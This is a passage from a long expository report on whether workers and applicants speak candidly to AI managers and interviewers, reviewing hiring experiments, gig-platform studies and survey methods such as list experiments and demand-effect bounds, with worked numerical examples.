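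Using such tools was not against the rules, so this doesn't show that people lie more to an AI judge. But the researchers also asked workers whether they had used a tool like ChatGPT, first without a reward and then with an extra dollar if their answer matched the result from AI-detection software. Here, an AI had real power over pay, and there was an independent check on whether workers had done something that some of them might have preferred to hide.

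The experiment doesn't directly test candor toward an AI boss, because the question came in an optional survey after the work was done, and the AI judge didn't ask it. The reward is also flawed because it pays people to agree with the software, so a worker whose own prose reads like ChatGPT's could gain by falsely confessing to using it.

When people describe themselves to an AI, they may also change what they emphasize. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) found that candidates for selection presented themselves as more analytical when they expected an AI to assess them, because they believed that AI particularly values analytical qualities. The evidence comes from twelve studies with more than 13,000 participants, according to the University of St.Gallen's *Artificial intelligence assessment changes human behaviour* (2025).

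This resembles the yes-men problem, except that people are adjusting to a stereotype about machines instead of a boss's stated opinion. The evidence bears more directly on candor than the work on motivation and fairness does, because it concerns what people say about themselves. But a difference in what people tell two audiences doesn't show which one heard the truth. A candidate may exaggerate how logical they are for the machine, or play it down for a human who seems to want a warm colleague. They may also be truthful with both but mention different strengths.

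People might change their complaints in the same way. Staff at Andon Market who think Luna cares only about numbers might tell it that the new schedule hurts sales and leave out that it ruins their sleep. The complaint would be true, but Luna wouldn't learn what bothered them most unless it asked about sleep.

### Job interviews

Job applicants have a strong reason to make themselves look good, and companies already use AI to interview them on a large scale. In the largest experiment, however, humans made all the hiring decisions. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, worked with a recruitment firm to randomly assign applicants for customer service jobs to a human interviewer, an AI voice interviewer, or a choice between the two. The final count was 67,056 applications, according to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in hiring. In every group,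 human recruiters assessed the interview and a standardized test before deciding whom to hire.

Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting* reports that applicants interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to receive an offer and 17% more likely to be at work 30 days after starting. They also gave more relevant information and fewer vague answers. None of this measures candor, since a clear and relevant answer can still be false. The retention figure is mildly reassuring, because more hires might have left early if the AI had mainly helped unsuitable people sound suitable. But 30 days is a short time, and someone can exaggerate in an interview and still keep the job.

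When applicants could choose their interviewer, 80% picked the AI. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes the choice as strategic, with applicants picking the interviewer with whom they expect to look stronger. Convenience probably mattered too, since the AI was always available. The 80% figure therefore doesn't show that applicants trusted the AI more. Similarly, if an employer lets workers choose whether to give feedback to a human or an AI, their preference won't show which one they tell more.

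A human also made the final decision in *Better Together* (2025), another experiment with AI interviews. Some recruiters received a report from the AI interview, and others relied on résumés. A hiring manager who didn't know which recruiters had seen the reports then interviewed the candidates the recruiters chose and passed or failed them. Only about a quarter of the applicants invited to the AI interview completed it, so we don't know what the rest would have said.

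In *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) tested whether applicants drop out when they know an AI will judge their answers. They advertised real technology jobs in the United States and received 3,296 applications. Most applicants got an invitation to record answers to five questions. The invitation said whether an AI or the hiring team would evaluate the answers. Completion was only three percentage points lower among applicants told that an AI would evaluate their answers, a difference that could be due to chance. It is not clear who made the final hiring decisions.

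Being asked to record an interview had a far larger effect. Only 40% of those applicants finished the interview, compared with 68% of applicants invited to a live video call with a human. In a control group that only had to click a link to confirm their interest, 85% did so. Strong candidates dropped out too. In a separate experiment with 606 people who imagined receiving one of the invitations, recorded interviews seemed less fair than live ones. So if few people answer an AI's survey, the employer shouldn't assume they object to the AI, because they may object to talking to a camera.

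Researchers could use the recordings to test whether an AI judge affects candor, because one interview question was about a time when the applicant was overwhelmed or stressed. They could compare how serious a difficulty people admitted to when they expected an AI judge and when they expected a human one. Avery and colleagues instead studied who finished the interviews, how the AI and professional recruiters scored them, and how well the scores predicted later careers. Comparing the answers would still need care, since people who will only talk frankly to a human may have dropped out.

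### Why scenarios and case studies disagree

People who imagine having an AI manager usually dislike the idea, while people who have one often say they are fairly content. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2024) argue in *Toward human-centered AI management* that studies of both groups are misleading, in opposite directions. In scenario studies, people overestimate how strongly and for how long they will react to a change. They also rely on news coverage, which is mostly negative. Because it is hard to predict how they would feel after a year under an AI manager, they may answer an easier question, such as whether they would like to switch to one today.

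Case studies, such as those of drivers managed by apps, draw on real experience but tend to make AI management look better than it is. Companies adopt it first where it works best, and people who can't stand it may leave. These studies also usually lack a comparable group with a human manager. Workers who fear for their jobs may exaggerate their satisfaction because they believe someone is monitoring their answers. Citing satisfied workers as evidence that people can be candid under an AI is therefore circular, because it assumes they answered candidly.

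One contrast in the paper is weaker than it looks. Dong and colleagues write that people in scenario studies expect to be reluctant to share feelings with an AI manager, while workers in case studies can be quite comfortable disclosing emotions to a computer. But one of the two studies they cite for the second claim is the 2014 experiment by Lucas and colleagues, whose animated interviewer had no power over anyone. Workers might talk quite differently to an AI manager.

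The experiments by Wang and colleagues don't fit the pattern, since they used scenarios but favored the AI. Wang and colleagues suggest that people liked their AI boss because it asked for their opinions, while participants in earlier research only received its orders. Scenarios may also exaggerate people's courage as well as their dislike of AI. Readers can easily imagine the embarrassment of criticizing a manager to his face, and they can tell that a machine would spare them this, but they are less likely to feel threatened by a pay cut that will never come. If so, the scenarios reflect the embarrassment that a machine reduces but mostly miss the fear of its power.

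To avoid both kinds of error, Dong and colleagues recommend giving people real paid work and assigning them to managers at random. They tried this with 504 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for money. They found no significant difference between AI and human management in performance, motivation, sense of fairness or commitment. An AI really did manage some of these workers, but the job lacked the long-term commitment of ordinary employment, and the study again compared performance and feelings rather than candor.

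A change to the Minecraft workplace could test how a manager's power affects candor. Workers would still rate the manager's fairness after each round, but the researchers would tell half of them that the manager reads the ratings before setting the next wage, and the other half that only the researchers see them. If workers rated human managers higher when the managers could see the ratings, the gap would estimate how much a human manager's power reduces candor. The same gap under the AI manager would estimate the effect of the AI's power, and comparing the two would show whether workers lose more or less candor under an AI.

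About 350 people give an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.3 standard deviations between two groups. This experiment would need about 1,400 people to detect a difference of that size between two gaps, almost four times as many workers as the Minecraft experiment had.

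## Learning from workers managed by software platforms

Software has held power over people's work for more than a decade. By 2015, Uber had about 400,000 drivers in the United States, and its app offered them passengers, raised and lowered fares, and collected the ratings they needed to keep working. Unlike the players in the Minecraft experiment, some of these drivers lived on their earnings from the app. The software couldn't hold a conversation, though, so research on platform workers can teach us more about power than about being questioned by a machine.

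### How a platform can affect a worker

*Artificial intelligence at work* (Woodcock, 2022) divides managerial control into directing the work, evaluating it and disciplining the worker. Factories and call centers have long automated parts of this, but they still rely on human supervisors. Ride-hailing and delivery platforms do much of it with software. Workers get directions through a smartphone, the system measures their performance, and a poor record can lead to "deactivation", which suspends them or removes them permanently.

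Rosenblat and Stark (2016), in *Algorithmic Labor and Information Asymmetries*, described how this felt to Uber drivers. They gathered about 1,350 items over nine months from five forums for drivers, including emails from Uber's support staff, and interviewed seven drivers. Drivers had about 15 seconds to accept a request and couldn't see the destination or fare first. In Savannah, Georgia, the shortest trips paid drivers at most $3.20 before gas, but drivers who canceled unprofitable trips risked deactivation.

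Passengers rated Uber drivers from one to five stars, and drivers needed an average of around 4.6 to stay on the app. Uber usually averaged the last 500 rated trips, so a single one-star rating among 499 fives lowered the average by less than 0.01. However, some drivers received deactivation notices based on their last 25 or 50 trips. In 25 trips, three one-star ratings bring an otherwise perfect average down to 4.52. Passengers couldn't rate Uber separately from the driver, so a driver could lose stars for something the company had done.

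Drivers responded by offering passengers bottled water and phone chargers and trying to guess who wanted to chat. A driver who is friendly to a rude passenger is hiding a feeling from someone with power over their rating. But nobody asked the driver for an opinion, so this is evidence about behavior at work rather than candor.

### Caution about rules that nobody can see

When rules are hidden, people may avoid doing things the rules allow. Suppose an app underpays a courier by $5, and she thinks a complaint has an even chance of getting the money back, so complaining is worth $2.50 to her on average. She doesn't know whether the app offers less work to people who complain. If she sees even a 1% chance that complaining will lose her a week's earnings of $500, the expected loss is $5, which is more than the expected gain, so she doesn't complain.

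Even if a platform has never punished anyone for complaining, a courier who stays quiet won't find that out, so her caution can last indefinitely. A published rule that complaints don't affect job offers would help only if she believed it. Platforms also have a reason to keep their scoring rules secret, because workers who knew the rules could game them.

For *The Invisible Cage*, Rahman (2021) drew on more than three years of interviews, archival data and observations as a registered user to study freelancers whose platform scored them by criteria they could not work out. Some freelancers experimented to find out what moved their scores, while others limited what they did on the platform. Their reactions depended on how successful they were, how much they relied on the platform for work and whether their scores had fallen before. If survey answers follow the same pattern, the bias in them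 will differ even between workers who face the same algorithm.

In *Pacifying the Algorithm* (2020), Bucher, Schou and Waldkirch analyzed 12,294 comments from an online community of freelancers. They found "anticipatory compliance", in which workers obey rules they only assume the algorithm has. To keep their place on the platform, freelancers undervalued their work, approached fewer clients, avoided drawing attention to themselves and kept their emotions in check.

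The last two habits come closest to a loss of candor. A freelancer who tries not to attract the platform's attention will probably give a bland answer when the platform asks how things are going. Bucher and colleagues studied what freelancers wrote about their caution, and Rahman studied how they dealt with their scores, but neither study compared what workers believed with what they told the platform. The studies also lacked a matching group of freelancers with a human boss, who might have been just as careful.

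### Why some workers speak up and call it useless

*Voice in the algorithmic era* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyzed anonymous questionnaires from 260 food delivery riders and ride-hailing drivers in China. Workers who felt more controlled by the platform's algorithm also said they spoke up more, which seems to contradict the idea that control by software keeps people quiet. The correlation was 0.46, so differences in perceived control account for about 21% of the variation in how much workers said they spoke up.

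The researchers also interviewed 22 workers, many of whom thought complaining was useless. A driver for Didi, a Chinese ride-hailing company, had stopped answering the company's questionnaires for that reason. A delivery rider said the platform fined him 400 yuan after his station manager told him to confirm an order that hadn't reached the customer. The manager promised to sort it out by the end of the month, but hadn't done so by the time the rider left. Another rider did get his problem solved, although he found the process convoluted.

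Liang and colleagues also describe widespread job insecurity. Some workers felt too old to find other work, one had children to support and another couldn't understand his contract. This insecurity gives people a reason to be afraid, but none of the quoted workers said a platform had punished them for complaining. One driver had never raised the subject of commission because he considered it "meaningless". The interviews therefore contain more evidence that workers thought complaining was pointless than that they were afraid to do it. Still, a frightened worker might find it easier to tell a stranger that complaining is pointless than to admit being afraid.

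The survey and the interviews are easier to reconcile given what the survey questions measured. A worker could score high on perceived control without being afraid. One statement on that scale was that algorithms intelligently assign the worker's tasks, and a rider could agree with it because the app was useful. The scale for speaking up had only three items, including one about offering ideas for new policies and procedures. A rider who suggested a better pickup point every month would score high on it even if nothing ever changed.

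A correlation also can't show how much speaking up achieves. Suppose workers who feel strongly controlled make four suggestions a year and other workers make two. Perceived control and speaking up will be positively correlated even if the platform acts on only one suggestion in 50.

Liang and colleagues attribute the correlation between perceived control and speaking up to fairness. They argue that clear instructions, regular feedback and consistent penalties make an algorithm seem fair, and that workers who feel fairly treated want to help the platform improve. Their published correlations fit this explanation. Among workers who found the algorithm equally fair, the correlation would be only about 0.02.

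But the same numbers would appear if workers who liked the platform simply agreed with every favorable statement about it. The fairness scale also included a statement about having been able to express one's views on the platform's procedures, which is close to speaking up itself. The interviews complicate the theory too, since some workers had complained because they thought they were being treated unfairly. One Didi driver objected, without success, to discounts that came out of drivers' pay.

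The link between seeing the algorithm as fair and speaking up was stronger among workers who thought the platform would value their advice. This may be the most believable part of the result, and it matches the earlier prediction that people speak up when they expect it to help. However, workers answered all the questions at one time, so the survey can't show what caused what. Workers who speak up may get better explanations and then find the algorithm fairer. The survey also included only people who were still working, so it would have missed any who complained, lost hope and quit.

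Even a perfect version of this survey would not show what workers tell the platform. The answers were anonymous and went to university researchers, who had no power over anyone's orders or ratings. This makes the answers more trustworthy evidence of what workers think, but it also removes the pressure whose effect we want to measure. A rider might truthfully tell a researcher that he often makes suggestions, yet never have told the platform what bothers him most.

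To measure the loss of candor, researchers would need to compare answers to a questionnaire from the platform with answers to one from outsiders, much as the soldiers' two forms were compared. They would also have to count the workers who didn't answer, because people like the disillusioned Didi driver would be missing from the platform's results.

### Official channels and forums

Some platforms invite workers' opinions, but only on certain subjects. Gegenhuber, Ellmer and Schüssler (2021), in *Microphones, not megaphones*, studied six medium-sized German platforms for crowdwork, in which a large pool of people completes tasks online. The platforms let workers suggest improvements to the workflow but gave them no share in the company's decisions. Such a channel may collect honest comments about confusing task instructions but almost none about pay.

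A company can also commission a survey in which workers can easily tell which answer it wants. In a survey that Uber commissioned in 2015, 85% of drivers agreed that flexibility was a major reason for driving, a point Uber's advertisements to drivers also made. The drivers may well have been sincere, since a Didi driver also praised flexibility to Liang and colleagues, who had no stake in the answer. But when a company asks drivers about its main selling point, a high rate of agreement is weak evidence of how satisfied they are overall.

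Drivers sounded much angrier on their forums. When Uber cut fares and told them that extra demand would raise their earnings, they called this "Uber math" and "propaganda". But at least one driver also criticized Uber directly. He worked in Raleigh, North Carolina, and told Rosenblat and Stark that he had emailed the company to ask why it was taking an extra 8% for doing nothing different. Uber replied that he would make more money, and he answered that Uber would be the one making more.

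His bluntness achieved little. Support staff mostly sent standard replies. Some drivers called the staff "Uber's robots" and wrote "escalate to manager" in their messages, hoping to reach someone with more authority. Believing that no one important will read their messages may make drivers candid with a support desk, but it may also make them stop writing.

Official channels can also hide complaints from other workers. Annenberg School for Communication's *When Child Care and Domestic Gig Workers Have Problems* describes research on Care.com, an online marketplace for care work. When people complained on the company's social media pages, the company asked them to send a private message instead, so each person could easily have thought they were the only one with the problem. Ticona, one of the researchers, suggests that being redirected may be why people turned to review sites. She and a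 colleague analyzed more than 2,000 posts on six such sites, where workers and clients responded to one another's stories.

*You Can't Pick Up a Phone and Talk To Someone*, a study of Uber drivers in Australia, attributes the low level of collective dissent in this kind of work partly to management by algorithm. Workers may be talking where the company can't easily hear them. *A Systematic Review on Worker Voice in the Platform Economy* (2025) calls this "grassroots voice", expressed through workers' own social ties and technology. Earlier studies that Liang and colleagues review found workers using messaging groups to share information, support one another and organize action. Platform workers have also sometimes logged off together in protest.

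Small messaging groups whose members know one another are probably the best place to hear what workers tell their peers, but outsiders can rarely read them. Larger groups are easier to study but less private. One forum that Rosenblat and Stark read was closed to nonmembers but had about 5,100 members, so a cautious driver might assume that someone from Uber was among them.

Workers also have to consider other workers' reactions. *Just Another Voice in the Crowd?* (2024), also by Bucher, Schou and Waldkirch, compares the official community of Upwork, a freelancing platform, with an unofficial one on Reddit. Freelancers signaled their status and group membership when they posted, and they formed factions that amplified insiders and muted outsiders. A freelancer who likes the platform may keep quiet in a forum full of people who hate it. Moving a discussion off the company's website reduces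 the company's influence, but workers still face the pressure to agree with their peers that Kuran described.

Forums also attract people with something to complain about. In *Algorithmic Management and Gig-Worker Sentiment over Time*, Batu, Alan and colleagues (2026) used software to classify 10,000 online texts about gig work from 2025. Negative texts were more common than neutral or positive ones, and frustration, anxiety and anger were prominent. Batu and colleagues caution that humor, sarcasm and community customs shape what people post, so the texts don't measure how individual workers feel.

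Even if every poster is candid, a forum could be mostly negative if unhappy drivers are more likely to post. If 300 of 1,000 drivers are unhappy, and 20% of the unhappy drivers and 2% of the others post, the forum will have 60 unhappy posters and 14 contented ones. About 81% of the posters will be unhappy, compared with 30% of all drivers.

If a platform's own survey found that 10% of these drivers were unhappy, the true figure would lie between the survey's and the forum's, but we couldn't tell where from those two figures alone. Averaging them would give about 46%, which would also be wrong. Forums are more useful for learning what can go wrong than for estimating how often it does. A collector who learns from a forum that passengers make false accusations to get refunds can then ask a representative sample of drivers whether this has happened to them.

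### When answers can train a replacement

Workers may also hold back because an employer could use what they reveal to replace them. Cullen, Li and Li (2025), in *Labor as Capital*, tested this with 1,039 full-time workers in the United States, recruited through Prolific, a paid survey website. Each worker watched one of two videos, both about two minutes long. Both showed AI handling customer calls, expense reports and presentations, but only one explained that AI systems can learn these skills from recordings of people at work.

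Workers who saw that explanation were less willing to document their work, record a demonstration of their skills, accept more monitoring, or hand over work-related personal messages and AI prompts. An index of these five kinds of withholding rose by 35% in relative terms, which doesn't mean that 35% of workers would refuse. An index of slowing down, lowering quality or evading monitoring rose by 19%, but this could be due to chance.

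These were mostly statements of intent, and the workers made them to researchers rather than to their employers. Cullen and colleagues therefore also asked the workers to decide on the spot whether to let their survey answers be used to develop an AI that imitates survey takers. Most agreed, but the workers who had seen the explanation were about 3% less willing, a difference that was only marginally significant.

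The 3% and 35% results may be closer than they look, because the first is a fall in willingness and the second is a rise in unwillingness. If 90% of the comparison group had agreed, a 3% fall would bring agreement down to about 87% and raise refusals from 10% to about 13%, a relative increase of 27%.

Cullen and colleagues also built a model in which it makes sense for workers to withhold what they know. Suppose a worker produces $100 a day and can bargain for half of it, so her wage is $50. Her employer then trains an AI on records of her work, and the AI can produce $40 a day without her. She and the employer now bargain only over the other $60, so her wage falls to $30. If she had withheld enough to limit the AI to $10 a day, her wage would be $45. Withholding benefits her as long as the extra $15 matters more to her than the effort of hiding what she knows.

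Her choice also depends on what her coworkers do. If their records have already made the AI nearly as good as it can get, she has little left to protect and may as well share what she knows. If they have all held back, her knowledge could improve the AI a lot, so she has more reason to hold back too. An employer could therefore find that one team documents everything while a similar team documents almost nothing.

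About 70% of the workers who learned how AI uses such records liked the idea of individually owning and selling their work data. In the model, individual ownership removes workers' reason to withhold what they know, but each worker who sells makes it easier for the employer to do without the others. If workers instead own the data together and bargain as a group, they share what they know, and both they and the employer end up better off than they would be without AI. The model leaves out disagreements within the group, which could be serious if some workers' knowledge is worth much more than others'.

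This kind of withholding is a loss of voice rather than candor, unless workers pretend they have nothing more to tell. It can also happen under a kind and trustworthy boss. If Luna asked a shop assistant how she calms angry customers, the assistant might give a short answer even if she didn't fear punishment, because a full one could help Andon Labs run the next shop without her.

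## Testing a set of answers for lost candor

Asking people whether they held back is a weak test, as the soldiers' answers about their health forms suggested. *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026) reports that 64% of 66 people felt free to express themselves with an AI interviewer, and 47% felt less pressure than they would have with a human researcher. Nobody compared their answers with those given to a human, so they may have felt freer without saying anything different.

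Better tests compare answers collected under different conditions, or compare answers with something other than answers. The most convincing of them is an experiment.

### Varying the asker and its power

Imagine a warehouse company that wants to know how many of its 2,000 workers have a problem with their schedule. It randomly divides them into four groups of 500. An AI questions two of the groups and a person questions the other two. In one group of each pair, the asker also sets the workers' shifts for the next month. In the other, the asker works for an outside research firm, decides nothing about the workers and gives the company only totals. Here are some invented results:

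| Share reporting a problem | Asker has no power | Asker has power | Lost to power |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI asks | 40% | 28% | 12 points |
| Human asks | 34% | 20% | 14 points |
| Gained by having an AI ask | 6 points | 8 points | |

Because assignment was random, all four groups should have about the same number of real problems. Power therefore reduces reporting by 12 points when an AI asks and by 14 when a person does.

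When an AI manager has power over workers, 28% of them report problems to it, compared with 20% who report to a human boss, 34% who report to a human outsider, and 40% who report to the same AI when it has no power over them. A firm selling AI managers could therefore truthfully advertise 40% more reports than a human boss gets, even though three in ten of the workers who would have told the AI about a problem keep quiet once it sets their shifts. If a company now relies on human managers to collect complaints and can change only one thing, it would gain 8 percentage points by replacing them with AI managers and 14 by sending a person with no power over the workers.

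With 500 people in each group, the 12-point loss has a margin of error of about 6 points, so the company can be confident that power matters. It can't tell whether power matters less when an AI holds it, because the two losses differ by only 2 points, with a margin of about 8. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small, the company would need about 65,000 workers.

The experiment works only if the groups differ in nothing else. To keep their human and AI interviews comparable, Guven and colleagues gave both kinds of interviewer the same chat window and interview guide, seated the students in a separate room from the interviewers, and ran both kinds of interview in parallel. Even so, the AI asked many more questions, so the warehouse company should ask its main question first, in identical words, before any interviewer can improvise.

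The test should also count the people who don't answer. If frightened workers skip the survey, the share of respondents who report problems could look the same in every group. The percentages in the table should therefore be out of everyone invited.

Some workers won't believe that the outside firm will keep its promise. If these doubters make up a quarter of the workers, answer the firm as cautiously as they would answer their boss, and have as many problems as everyone else, the experiment will measure only three quarters of the effect. A measured loss of 12 points would then mean a real loss of 16 points among workers who believe the promise. The company can ask people afterward who they think will read their answers, but it shouldn't drop the doubters from the analysis, because that would undo the random assignment.

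The promises also have to be true, because a company that lies about who reads the answers will get worse answers next time. Workers on the same shift will tell each other what they were promised, so the company may need to assign whole warehouses to each condition, which requires more people to get the same precision. A shop with a handful of staff, like Andon Market, can't run this experiment.

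A partial version of this test is still useful. Jabarian and Henkel varied whether a person or a machine interviewed job applicants, but humans made every hiring decision. Their design can therefore show the effect of a machine interviewer, but not the effect of giving the machine power over the decision.

### Hiding the answer in a count

A list experiment can work without anyone giving up power. Suppose another company randomly divides 1,500 workers into three groups of 500. Each worker in the first group reads four harmless statements, such as "I travel to work by bus", and reports how many are true. Workers in the second group do the same with those four statements plus a fifth, "My manager gives out shifts unfairly". Workers in the third group say directly whether they agree with the statement about shifts.

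The first group's average count is 2.10 and the second group's is 2.45. Agreeing with the extra statement adds one to a person's count, so the difference of 0.35 means that 35% agree with it. If only 20% agree when asked directly, the gap is 15 percentage points.

If the counts have a standard deviation of 1, the 15-point estimate has a standard error of about 6.6 points. The variance of each group's average is 1/500, or 0.002, so the difference between the two averages has a variance of 0.004. The direct question adds 0.2 × 0.8/500, or 0.00032, for a total of 0.00432, and the square root of that is 0.066. The 95% interval is 15 plus or minus 13, or about 2 to 28 points.

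That range is too wide to help a manager much. If the direct figure of 20% is about right, a gap of 2 points would mean that one in 11 of the workers who think the shifts are unfair is hiding it, while a gap of 28 points would mean that well over half are.

To halve the width of the interval, the company needs four times as many people, or 6,000. With 500 people per group, a true gap of 15 points would reach statistical significance only about 63% of the time. Raising this to 80% takes about 750 people per group, and detecting a 5-point gap 80% of the time takes nearly 7,000 per group. Most of the uncertainty comes from the two list groups, so extra people should go into those instead of the direct group.

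For a small workforce, the direct question may be the better choice even though it is biased. Blair and colleagues calculate that with 1,000 people, a list experiment gives a closer estimate of how common something is only if the direct question is off by more than about 5.5 percentage points. Comparing groups is harder still. With 2,000 people, a list experiment can reliably detect a difference between two groups' true views only if it is more than 20 points. An employer of that size therefore can't expect a list experiment to show that its temporary workers are unhappier than its permanent ones unless the difference is that large.

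A double list experiment gives a more precise estimate from the same number of people. Everyone sees two lists of different harmless statements, and the researcher adds the sensitive statement to one of them at random. This halves the variance, as doubling the sample would. Including two harmless statements that rarely both apply to the same person also improves precision, because the counts then vary less.

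*Social desirability bias in attitudes towards sexism and DEI policies* (Boring and Delfgaauw, 2024) reports a list experiment with more than 1,600 workers in male-dominated industries, such as finance and engineering, in France and the United States. Agreement that diversity, equity and inclusion policies "do more good than harm" was 18 points higher when answers were visible than when the list hid them. Managers supported the policies more than other employees did when answers were visible, but less when they were hidden.

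The undercounting that probably skewed the Russian list experiments could also have made hidden support look low here. But Boring and Delfgaauw ran another list with a harmless extra statement, about having a Netflix subscription, and found no significant gap. Any company running a list experiment should include a check like this. In the warehouse example, undercounting would lower the 35% estimate, so the true gap would be larger than 15 points.

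An online panel company ran the survey in France and the United States, and the workers' employers had no part in it. The 18 points therefore reflect what workers hide from strangers. Workers might hide more from a boss who had introduced the policies.

A list can also fail to hide the sensitive answer. *Confidence interval for the sensitive fraction in Item Count Technique model* (2024) points out that if all five statements apply to someone, answering "five" reveals that the sensitive one does. The usual remedy is to include one harmless statement that hardly anyone agrees with. Boring and Delfgaauw first tested their lists on 167 people and replaced some of the statements.

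A gap of zero doesn't prove that everyone is candid, either, because some people's exaggeration can cancel out other people's concealment. *When Sensitivity Bias Varies Across Subgroups* (2024) used simulations to show that the usual list estimates also become biased when this happens, and that this could explain why some list experiments appear to fail.

Researchers have sometimes checked these methods against records of what each person had done. *The Social Desirability Atlas* (Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues, 2025) reviews such studies and concludes that list experiments and randomised response (in which people are told at random whether to answer truthfully) sometimes fail to make answers more accurate. The instructions can confuse people, and the elaborate secrecy may make a question seem more dangerous.

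### Comparing answers with what people did

When a question is about an event, the collector may have a record of it. Suppose a company's door logs show that 100 of 500 workers missed a break last week. Sixty of those 100 say they took all their breaks, a false negative rate of 60%. Eight of the 400 who took all their breaks say they missed one, a false positive rate of 2%. If people were just misreading the question, the two rates would be closer together.

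Forgetting could also produce this pattern, because people forget missed breaks more easily than they invent them. The company should add a question whose welcome answer is "yes", such as whether the worker completed an optional safety course. If many people who skipped the course say they completed it, forgetting is a poor explanation for both results.

Bursztyn and colleagues found this reversal across a range of topics. People who had done something undesirable often denied it, while hardly anyone falsely confessed. For desirable behavior such as voting, people more often falsely claimed to have done it than falsely denied it. In one study of business taxes in Uganda, 85% of tax evaders denied evading them.

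Each answer has to be checked against that person's own record, because comparing totals can mislead. In the first American National Election Study, in 1952, 74% of respondents said they had voted, but official turnout was 63%. Some of the gap may be because voters were more willing than nonvoters to take part in the survey. A wrong answer also doesn't show why the person gave it. Blair and colleagues combined ten list experiments on turnout and concluded that embarrassment explains at most a small part of the overreporting, and memory probably explains more.

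People's ratings of their feelings can't be checked against a record, but they can be compared with later behavior, because unhappy people often leave. Kaiser and Oswald (2022), in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, followed large samples of people in Britain, Germany and Australia for up to 34 years. They compared people's ratings of their homes, relationships, jobs and health with what happened by the following year. People who gave lower ratings were more likely to move, separate, change jobs or go to the hospital, and the chance fell fairly steadily with each extra point. In all three countries, a single job satisfaction rating predicted job changes better than a set of facts such as income, education and family size.

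Scientific American's *How People Rate Pizza, Jobs and Relationships* reports that 25% of people who rated their job satisfaction 2 out of 7 quit, compared with 10% of those who rated it 6. The article says they quit within a quarter, but the study looked a year ahead. No employer was reading these answers, so they are a rough benchmark for candid ones.

Between ratings of 2 and 6, the chance of quitting falls by almost 4 percentage points per step. Suppose a company's staff rate their jobs at 6 on average, but 20% of them leave each year. The benchmark predicts that rate for people who answer between 3 and 4, which suggests that fear or politeness may have inflated the staff's ratings. But staff could also be leaving for a better-paying warehouse nearby, so the mismatch is only a reason to look further.

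The company could also check whether staff who give lower ratings leave more often. If ratings don't predict who leaves, they probably contain little information about how people feel. However, this check can't detect a shift that everyone shares. If every worker adds two points to their rating, those with the lowest ratings are still the most likely to quit, so the ratings predict departures just as well as before.

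The company could improve this check by adding an experiment. It could randomly give half its staff a form that their manager reads and the other half the same form from an outside firm. The firm would then link both sets of answers to later departures. If the answers given to the outside firm predicted departures much better, that would be good evidence that people hide their feelings from the manager. But linking requires names, and asking for names may itself make people cautious.

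Quitting is least informative about the people who depend most on the job, because they can't afford to leave. A company might look instead at how often workers take sick leave or ask to change teams, and a public service could count how many people switch to another provider when one is available. Power can distort these measures too. A worker who is afraid of the boss may come in sick, and a family with only one food bank in reach will keep using it even if it treats them badly. Low turnover is therefore not good evidence that people are treated well when they have nowhere else to go.

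### Warning signs and innocent explanations

A collector with one finished survey and no records can still look for patterns that the reporting model predicts. None of these patterns proves that answers are distorted, because each can have other causes.

One possible sign of lost candor is bunching at the top of the scale or just above a cutoff. But Kaiser and Oswald found that most people in Australia and Germany gave ratings between 7 and 10 in surveys that no boss would see, so a cluster of 8s is normal. Bunching just above a cutoff is more suspicious, particularly if the cluster moves when the cutoff does. If managers start calling in everyone who answers below 6 instead of below 5, and the 5s turn into 6s within a month, the new cutoff is a more likely explanation than better jobs.

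Missing answers are another warning sign, especially among the people with the most to lose. If 90% of permanent staff answer a survey but only 50% of temporary staff do, fear might explain the difference. But temporary staff may also work nights, have no company email address or struggle with the language of the form. Comparing which questions people skip can help distinguish fear from other causes. Someone short of time will skip questions about the canteen as readily as questions about the manager, while someone who is afraid will mostly skip the ones about the manager.

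The collector can also work out how much the missing answers could matter. Suppose 70 of 100 workers reply and seven of them, or 10%, report a problem. The true figure for all 100 is 7% if none of the other 30 has a problem, and 37% if all of them do. Even if everyone who replied was candid, the 10% figure could be as much as 27 points too low.

Answers may also shift suddenly when the collector's authority changes. Suppose 30% of a shop's workers reported a pay problem in May, an AI manager took control of pay in June, and 18% reported one in July. The workers may have become afraid to complain, or the AI may have fixed the payroll. If reports at the chain's other shops fell from 30% to 26% over the same months, perhaps because a busy season ended, 8 points of the 12-point drop remain to be explained. The company could then check whether payroll errors fell too. It could also look at answers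 about subjects the AI doesn't control, such as the commute. If complaints about the commute fell just as sharply, the workers may have become more cautious about everything, though they may also be in a better mood.

For a charity, the jump would probably go the other way. Reports of hardship could rise as soon as an AI started using them to allocate food, either because families exaggerate or because those in trouble now have a reason to mention it.

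### Measuring the pull of the expected answer

People also change their answers to fit what they think the collector hopes to hear, which economists call a demand effect. *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth, 2018) puts limits on this effect by deliberately increasing the pressure. The researchers told some participants, "We expect that participants who are shown these instructions will" give, work or invest more than they normally would, and said to others that they expected less. If these messages influence participants more than the hints already in the study, the average without any pressure must lie between the two groups' averages.

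An outside researcher could use this in a staff survey. Half the staff would read, "I expect people who see this message to rate the new schedule higher than they normally would." The other half would read the same message with "lower" instead of "higher". If the averages are 6.6 and 6.2, the average without any demand effect should lie between them. Each version refers only to the people who read it, so the researcher can honestly send both. De Quidt and colleagues also found that asking the same people again at the end of a study, with the message added, gave similar limits, so the method doesn't need a larger sample.

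The researchers tried the method on 11 tasks, including sharing money with a stranger and pressing keys for pay, with about 19,000 people online. The two groups differed by only 0.13 standard deviations on average. The difference was about 0.6 with a much stronger message, which told one group "You will do us a favor if you" do more than normal and asked the other to do less. The method fails if too many people do the opposite of what the researcher wants, but only about 5% did so, while 65% went along with the stronger message and 30% didn't change their behavior.

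These numbers are reassuring for ordinary research, but they don't carry over to feedback given to a boss, because the researchers had little power over the participants. Most participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, who needed good approval ratings to keep getting tasks. That might have made them eager to please, but a panel of more typical Americans responded about equally strongly.

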